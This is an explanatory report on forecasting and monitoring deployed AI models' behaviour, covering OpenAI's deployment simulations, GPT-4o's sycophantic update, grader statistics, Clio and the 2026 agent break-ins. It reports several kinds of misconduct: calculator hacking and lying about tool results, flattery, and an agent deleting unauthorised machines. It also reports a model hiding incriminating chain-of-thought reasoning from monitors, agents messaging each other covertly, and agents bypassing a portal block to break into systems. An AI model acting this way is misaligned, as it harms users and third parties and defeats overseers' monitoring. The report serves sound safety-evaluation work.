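2. Regenerate the next reply. The unreleased model answers the message in conditions as close as possible to ChatGPT's.
3. Audit the new replies. An automated system searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
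4. Freeze the graders and forecast the rates. Researchers add any new kinds of misbehaviour to the list, fix the instructions a grader will follow for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast, which the company can publish before release.
5. Measure again after release. The same graders label the released model's real conversations, and researchers compare the results with the forecast.

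Because the new model writes the replies, they can contain misbehaviour that never occurred in the original conversations. However, the method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone. The team tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

OpenAI already ran evaluations, called Challenging Prompts, on real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. These measure how models handle hard cases, but not how often users will see a failure. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content for 16.9% of the challenging prompts in that category, but in about 0.014% of its replies in deployment.

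### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dated August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and software first removed identifying information. OpenAI left out business accounts, its coding agent Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

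A grader based on GPT-5 checked each reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment, and the treatment of vulnerable users, such as reinforcing their delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, like inventing a tool's results.

The team registered forecasts in advance only for GPT-5.4. It reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models came out. The team filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

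To test whether the simulation could predict the direction of a change, the team looked at cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Across the three new releases, 13 such cases also had a Challenging Prompts result. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

The gap is partly due to the extremism category. None of the models produced extremist content on the challenging prompts, so that test predicted no change each time, and the team counted all three predictions as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Scoring every model at zero is a real weakness in a test, but it is different from predicting the wrong direction.

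The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further off. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for eight of the 20 categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2, in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use |
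|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

### The test against no change

The simplest alternative is to assume that nothing will change and use GPT-5.2's actual rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4. The team had registered a prediction that its simulation would do better than this, but the results didn't support it (p = 0.66).

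The test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual count. If a forecast gives a failure the probability p per reply, and the failure occurs in a share r of replies, the score is

−[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better, and badly underestimating a common failure raises the score most. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly worse average. It gained a lot by predicting that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts, where it predicted less than half of GPT-5.2's rate but the actual rate rose. The largest remaining loss was on calculator hacking.

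Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in categories whose rates changed more. It came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is a weaker defence of the simulation than it seems, because a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, and the no-change forecast was bound to be wrong by at least that factor in the 11 that did.

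The simulation's rate forecasts also beat estimates based on Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the team corrected this comparison after seeing the outcomes, and it doesn't treat the result as confirmatory. The original forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made before release, gave p = 0.13. The team reported all three versions of the analysis, and both errors it corrected had favoured the simulation.

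### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking.

It was also the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases, so it is the only available test of the audit in step 3. The team retrospectively simulated the release of GPT-5.1 using GPT-5's conversations and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is encouraging because nobody would have needed to write a test for that behaviour. But this is only one behaviour, it was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

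For GPT-5.4, calculator hacking produced the largest forecasting error in the study. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The rate had roughly tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, while the forecast would have led someone to expect that the problem was nearly solved.

To find the source of such errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Call the forecast F, the rate in this extra simulation S, and the actual rate A. Then

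A/F = (S/F) × (A/S)

The first factor compares the same model on old and new conversations, so it measures how much changes in what people ask distorted the forecast. The second compares the same model on simulated and real conversations of the same kind, so it measures how much the simulated environment differed from ChatGPT.

For calculator hacking, A/F is about 21. The team found that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most about 2.5, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that such errors arose mainly because theyیgenerated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves a browser tool, so it is probably more sensitive to such differences than, say,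 hate speech.

A developer can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations, but it can't measure the effect of changed conversations until people are using the new model. That effect was modest in this study, though usage does vary. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was deployed than they changed when the next one replaced it, although OpenAI was also updating ChatGPT's standing instructions during that time. The researchers concluded that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations.

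### Whether a replayed conversation looks like a test

Anthropic tries to correct for evaluation awareness by suppressing it inside the model. OpenAI instead uses conversations that don't look like tests. To check whether this works, OpenAI compared real GPT-5.2 conversations with simulated ones and with six groups of traditional evaluations, and measured awareness in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real use or a test. Two monitors checked the model's chain of thought, one for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and the other for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it.

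| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional evaluations were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

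The large difference from traditional evaluations is hard to explain away. The match between real and simulated use is less conclusive, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation begun by an older model, and it might detect the change of style. Similar averages also don't rule out that a model could distinguish a real conversation from its replay if shown both side by side.

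### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other computers, and one task can involve hundreds of these steps. To replay the task accurately, a developer would have to restore everything the agent interacted with. If the developer connected an unreleased agent to live systems instead, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during an evaluation.

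OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. The team tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, and found that four kinds of help made it more realistic:

- A record of the original task, so that a repeated command gets the same result and a failed connection fails again.
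- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator can actually run commands.
- A searchable collection of real tool responses from other tasks.
- Read-only access to network services.

The team then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to the real rates.

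This is strong evidence of realism, though only as far as GPT-5.4 can judge it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a later version of the test, judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. Sol picked the simulated transcript 42% of the time, so it could sometimes tell the difference. The record of the original task also helps less when a new model approaches the work differently, which a more capable model is more likely to do.

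### Public conversations for outside researchers

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. To see what outsiders could do instead, the team tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to share their chats in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. An outsider could use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to make fine comparisons.

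*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post by two of the researchers, covers more models. They found that WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations predate that model. Overall, errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories they considered most relevant to agents, which include calculator hacking, as in the other categories. This is not surprising, because about two thirds of WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

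Outsiders usually can't read a commercial model's full chain of thought. When the team hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how sure the model was.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, and the second judge they tried was an OpenAI model too. They had no real-use data from the other companies, so they could check the forecasts from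 WildChat only for OpenAI's models.

### Rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI says its experiments could measure failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. A replay will often contain no examples of rarer failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million messages, for example, a developer who replays a million has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for such failures, but they also recommend separate tests for rare and severe ones.

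New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find than known ones because the audit has to recognise them. The team searched GPT-5.4's real conversations and reported no new kind of misalignment above a rate of about 0.003%. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times among roughly 700,000 replies. OpenAI has tested a similar assumption for its monitor of coding agents, which rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that when OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still gave 95% of serious cases a rating of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them the rating of 3 that usually leads to human review.

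More sampling won't help with failures that involve a new ability. People don't ask a chatbot to do things they know it can't do, so its old conversations contain few of the requests that a much more capable model would get. The four models in the study were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well across a sudden jump in capability.

OpenAI also designed the method, chose the categories, supplied the graders and holds the data. It registered the forecasts and published the failed test, which makes the study more credible than most company reports on safety. But nobody outside the company appears to have replicated the study yet, and nobody could do so fully without access to the conversations.

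### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to use the method, though it has not always completed the fifth step. In the GPT-5.5 card, it called the estimates experimental and said that some had significant biases, which made the forecasts hard to interpret. thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5* that the new model seemed worse in some respects and much better in others when compared with GPT-5.4's real conversations, but about the same overall when compared with a replay of GPT-5.4.

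In July 2026, for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI made it standard to compare two simulations, so that errors common to both would largely cancel out. It forecast that the model would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It saw no calculator hacking. OpenAI tested each category for a change at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests, so with 20 categories, about two would appear to have changed by chance alone.

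The GPT-5.6 card should also have contained the results of the GPT-5.5 forecasts. OpenAI wrote that it could not check them fairly because it had since changed the simulation too much, and that it would prioritise such checks in future. The changes may well have been worthwhile, since the typical environment error was now a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. But a forecast that nobody can check afterwards loses the main advantage this method has over ordinary tests.

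The simulation of coding agents did better. It indicated that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of Sol. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the deletion on three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. The agreement between forecast and outcome is good evidence for the method, but the forecast did not rely only on an older model's conversations, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of Sol.

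In September, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. It also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, so some of the drop could be because misbehaviour was harder to detect.

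Astra was also better at staying within its authorised limits in other tests in the same overview, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. However, tests that a model can recognise as tests are weak support. According to the AI news site Transformer, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in its own tests of Astra that it did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. Astra should be less likely to recognise replayed tasks as tests, but replaying tasks doesn't make its reasoning any easier to read. OpenAI said that the findings show the need for ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought.

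## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and the monitoring of ordinary use

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had run its standard tests on the new version and tried it with expert testers and a small group of real users, but none of this stopped the release. Most public knowledge of the case comes from two OpenAI accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

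### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal helps determine how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

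An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.80 to 0.74. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.70. If two changes each moved 20% of the weight to user feedback, starting from zero, a developer who tested them one at a time would see no problem, even though the two together would favour the flattering answer.

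### The evidence before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test also looked good. In that test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers, who chatted with the model to form an impression of it, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

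None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related subjects such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The A/B test involved real users, but it measured whether they approved of the answers, and the training had just begun to reward the same kind of approval. The test and the training therefore shared a bias, and a larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

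OpenAI gave too little weight to other evidence. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and the testers had doubts. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over those doubts, and OpenAI itself called that decision wrong.

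That criticism is easier to make in hindsight. The testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they doubt most updates, their doubts in April were weak evidence. A company could find out by recording testers' impressions before each release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

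### Five days in use

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One user complained in a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The update had therefore been in use for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

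OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to test some updates on volunteers first and to announce even small updates, which it had not done in April. In training, it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

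The flattery was discovered quickly, largely because it was common and users could see it in their own conversations and complain publicly. For the same reason, replaying old conversations before release might have revealed it, if somebody had told a grader to look for it. Rarer failures, or ones that users don't recognise, require more systematic monitoring.

### Counting rare conversations

A company can run an automated grader over a sample of its traffic and count what the grader flags. When the behaviour is rare, most of the flags can be wrong even if the grader is good. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations contain the behaviour. The grader has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of those conversations, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, the expected results are:

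| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. Someone who counted every flag as correct would estimate the behaviour rate at 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate.

An analyst who knows the grader's error rates can correct the estimate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

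Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which is the true rate of 0.1%. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the analyst believed that rate to be 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall to 0.04%, and at 1.1% it would be negative.

Sending every flagged conversation to a second grader reduces false flags. If the second grader has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 81 correct flags and about 10 false ones remain, so 89% are correct. However, the two graders together miss 19 of the 100 real cases instead of 10. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent, since both graders could wrongly flag the same short story about suicide.

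OpenAI faced this problem when it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the estimates in the table below, along with results for an update to GPT-5. The fourth column is calculated from the company's automated tests on difficult conversations. In the tests on psychosis and mania, for example, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, so the unacceptable share fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%.

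| Signs in the conversation | Users per week | Messages | Drop in unacceptable responses, tests | Drop in unacceptable responses, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 94% | 80% |

The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to about 560,000 people (0.07%) and about 1.2 million people (0.15%). The estimates describe users' messages and don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition.

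OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially, and compared the difficulty to testing for a rare disease. If 0.01% of messages are true cases, a grader that catches 90% of them would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 11,000 other messages for half of its flags to be correct. OpenAI didn't publish its grader's error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far to trust the figures. The rows also use slightly different definitions, since the share of users with suicidal thoughts or plans counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages includes implicit ones.

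The last two columns allow a rough comparison between tests and real use. The tests correctly predicted a large improvement in all three areas, but they overstated it for psychosis and for emotional reliance. OpenAI had chosen the test conversations for their difficulty and said that the error rates on them don't represent ordinary traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the improvement in real use also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced, so the close match there may be partly luck. OpenAI gave only the size of each drop in real use, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many users still receive an unacceptable response.

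Experts also disagree about what counts as unacceptable. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so a grader that agreed perfectly with one clinician would still often disagree with another.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

A grader can count only what somebody has told it to look for. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to specify, without having staff read millions of private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

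1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups the similar ones into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and another check removes any that contain private information.
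5. Clio arranges the clusters into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio found problems that would have been hard to see in single conversations. In one cluster, many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable alone, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned them. Anthropic also used Clio in October 2024, when it released a model that could operate a computer and knew that it couldn't foresee every risk.

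The team also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. It had Claude score how concerning each conversation was and looked for clusters where the scores and the flags disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed how much damage a monster could do. They had often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text. But the comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

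Clio is a poor tool for finding rare events because it reports only patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it could miss a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. It might also have missed the flattery in GPT-4o. If an analyst uses Clio to group conversations by what users wanted, the clusters will be subjects such as cooking and coding, and a change of tone that affects every subject equally won't produce a new cluster. To find the change, the analyst would have to suspect a problem already and group the conversations by the model's tone instead.

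Privacy also conflicts with usefulness. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts. Private details can leak even with all the protections on, as Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* when they tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations. This matters more now that Anthropic has begun to let outside researchers run studies with Clio, in a pilot it presented in August 2026.

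### User reports and the NIST review

Users can report failures that graders and clustering miss, but the people who report are not representative. At a workshop that Rao and colleagues ran for their March 2026 report, NIST AI 800-4, one participant said that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. ChatGPT's thumbs-up data had the opposite problem in April 2025, because pleased users were rewarding the behaviour that OpenAI later withdrew.

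The OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT each run a database of incidents involving many AI systems, but they use different criteria for what to include. Workshop participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore mean that AI systems are causing more harm, or only that journalists are paying more attention.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

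- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operations: whether the service and its infrastructure run consistently.
- Human factors: how people and the system affect each other, and whether its outputs are clear and of high quality.
- Security: whether the system is open to attack or misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws and other rules.
- Large-scale impacts: whether it has wide effects on people's wellbeing.

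Sycophancy belongs mainly to human factors, the category in which the review found the widest range of unsolved problems. The workshop participants, who met in April and May 2025, raised human factors relatively more often than the published literature, which concentrates more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. In particular, they found too little research on feedback loops, in which people's behaviour and the system change in response to each other. GPT-4o's training on user ratings was such a loop.

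The review found two gaps that affect every category. Companies lack trusted standards for what to monitor and how, and they have little incentive to publish what they find. Among the narrower gaps, companies that monitor functionality often have no reliable set of correct answers to check a system's outputs against. Large-scale impacts are hard to record because harm can be spread over thousands of people, with no single case serious enough to count as an incident. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them as OpenAI withdrew its update, and it may never learn how people use the model.

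The review collects experts' opinions and published claims, so it doesn't measure how well any company monitors its systems. It is better evidence that practitioners lack agreed methods than that any particular method fails.

### Monitoring duties in the EU

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release by collecting and analysing data on their performance throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission says the reporting duty is meant to detect risks early and enable quick action, and has issued draft guidance with a template for the reports.

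In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as toys. The monitoring and reporting duties are in a different part of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026 to most systems in the product group. The same date appears to hold for the sensitive uses. However, the postponed part includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it isn't clear how much the duties require in practice before those rules apply.

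The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. This lets each company design a plan that suits its product, but it will probably make the plans harder to compare.

A general chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system under these rules. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A chatbot that is slightly too flattering to millions of people doesn't clearly fit any of these categories unless somebody can connect it to serious harm in a particular case.

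### The case for learning from release

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues argued that scientists should study AI systems partly as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their surroundings. They thought that studying internal mechanisms alone could not explain how machines behave among people and other machines. The GPT-4o case partly supports this view, because OpenAI recognised the flattery by watching how the model behaved with its users.

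The comparison with animals is imperfect because a species stays much the same while biologists study it. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so a careful study of one version could easily appear after the next had replaced it. Biologists can also usually watch their animals directly, but the companies that run chatbots control access to the conversations.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that whether a model's output is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email might be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud. If they are right, examining the model alone could not establish that it is safe. The GPT-4o case provides some support for this view too. OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt before it replaced the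 model. It also said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which made the same flattery more dangerous.

But the main change between 23 and 25 April was to the model, while the users and their problems stayed much the same. OpenAI largely fixed the fault by returning to the previous version. The harm a model does depends on its surroundings, but in the same surroundings some models are more likely to do harm than others, and developers can test for that difference before release.

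Developers usually defend learning from release on practical grounds. OpenAI wrote that it can't predict every issue, and that real use helps it notice subtle problems such as changes in tone. A company that releases an update gradually can find such problems while few people are exposed. Gradual release is sensible for problems that are common, visible and reversible, but a small trial can easily miss rare ones, as can a replay of old conversations. The flattery in GPT-4o was common enough to appear many times in a small trial, but OpenAI still missed it because it was measuring approval.

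The main objection is that the company learns about problems at the risk of harm to its users. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance, so people who relied on ChatGPT for advice didn't know that its character had changed. Some of the harms at issue are severe. The Australian Psychological Society reported in 2025 that the family of an American high school student was suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him to take his own life. The report doesn't connect this allegation to the April update.

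Testing updates on volunteers first answers part of this objection, because volunteers know they are in a test. But it also creates a distribution shift, since people who volunteer to try new software are probably less vulnerable on average than the users OpenAI is most worried about. Some harms are so grave that even one case would be too many, and neither using volunteers nor releasing an update gradually can justify learning about those harms by observing them.

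## The agent break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of this, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. OpenAI staff had seen agents breaking their restrictions as early as May, but the company did not recognise its own agents as the attackers until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

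### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, a model has to attack software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards in the versions its customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates in the table, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the alert of 27 June.

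| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and sees agents on the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
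| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up another message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of independent investigators publish their reports |

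The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets there. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

Detection delay is the time between an event and its recognition by someone who can act on it. OpenAI's delay was about eight days for the attack and more than two months for the unauthorised messages that made it possible. A shortage of data was not the main problem, since staff had seen some of the messages within weeks. OpenAI says that the people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

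Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner, which its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits to a monitoring system that uses language models to sort real warnings from routine activity. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to use an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own computers instead.

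### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into a government portal on 18 June. The portal publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got round the block, opened files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server.

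OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence that it had accessed patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, 2026). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

The delay was much longer than for Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past activity because of the July attack. It told the Australian government 30 days later, by emailing a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

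The Medicare case did little harm, but it matters for predicting agents' behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions to attack software, so their attack could be seen as a permitted activity taken too far, but the Medicare agent had an ordinary research task. Xun and colleagues also cite reports of agents that tried to hack government websites while retrieving data. An evaluator who looked for break-ins only in cybersecurity tests would miss cases like these.

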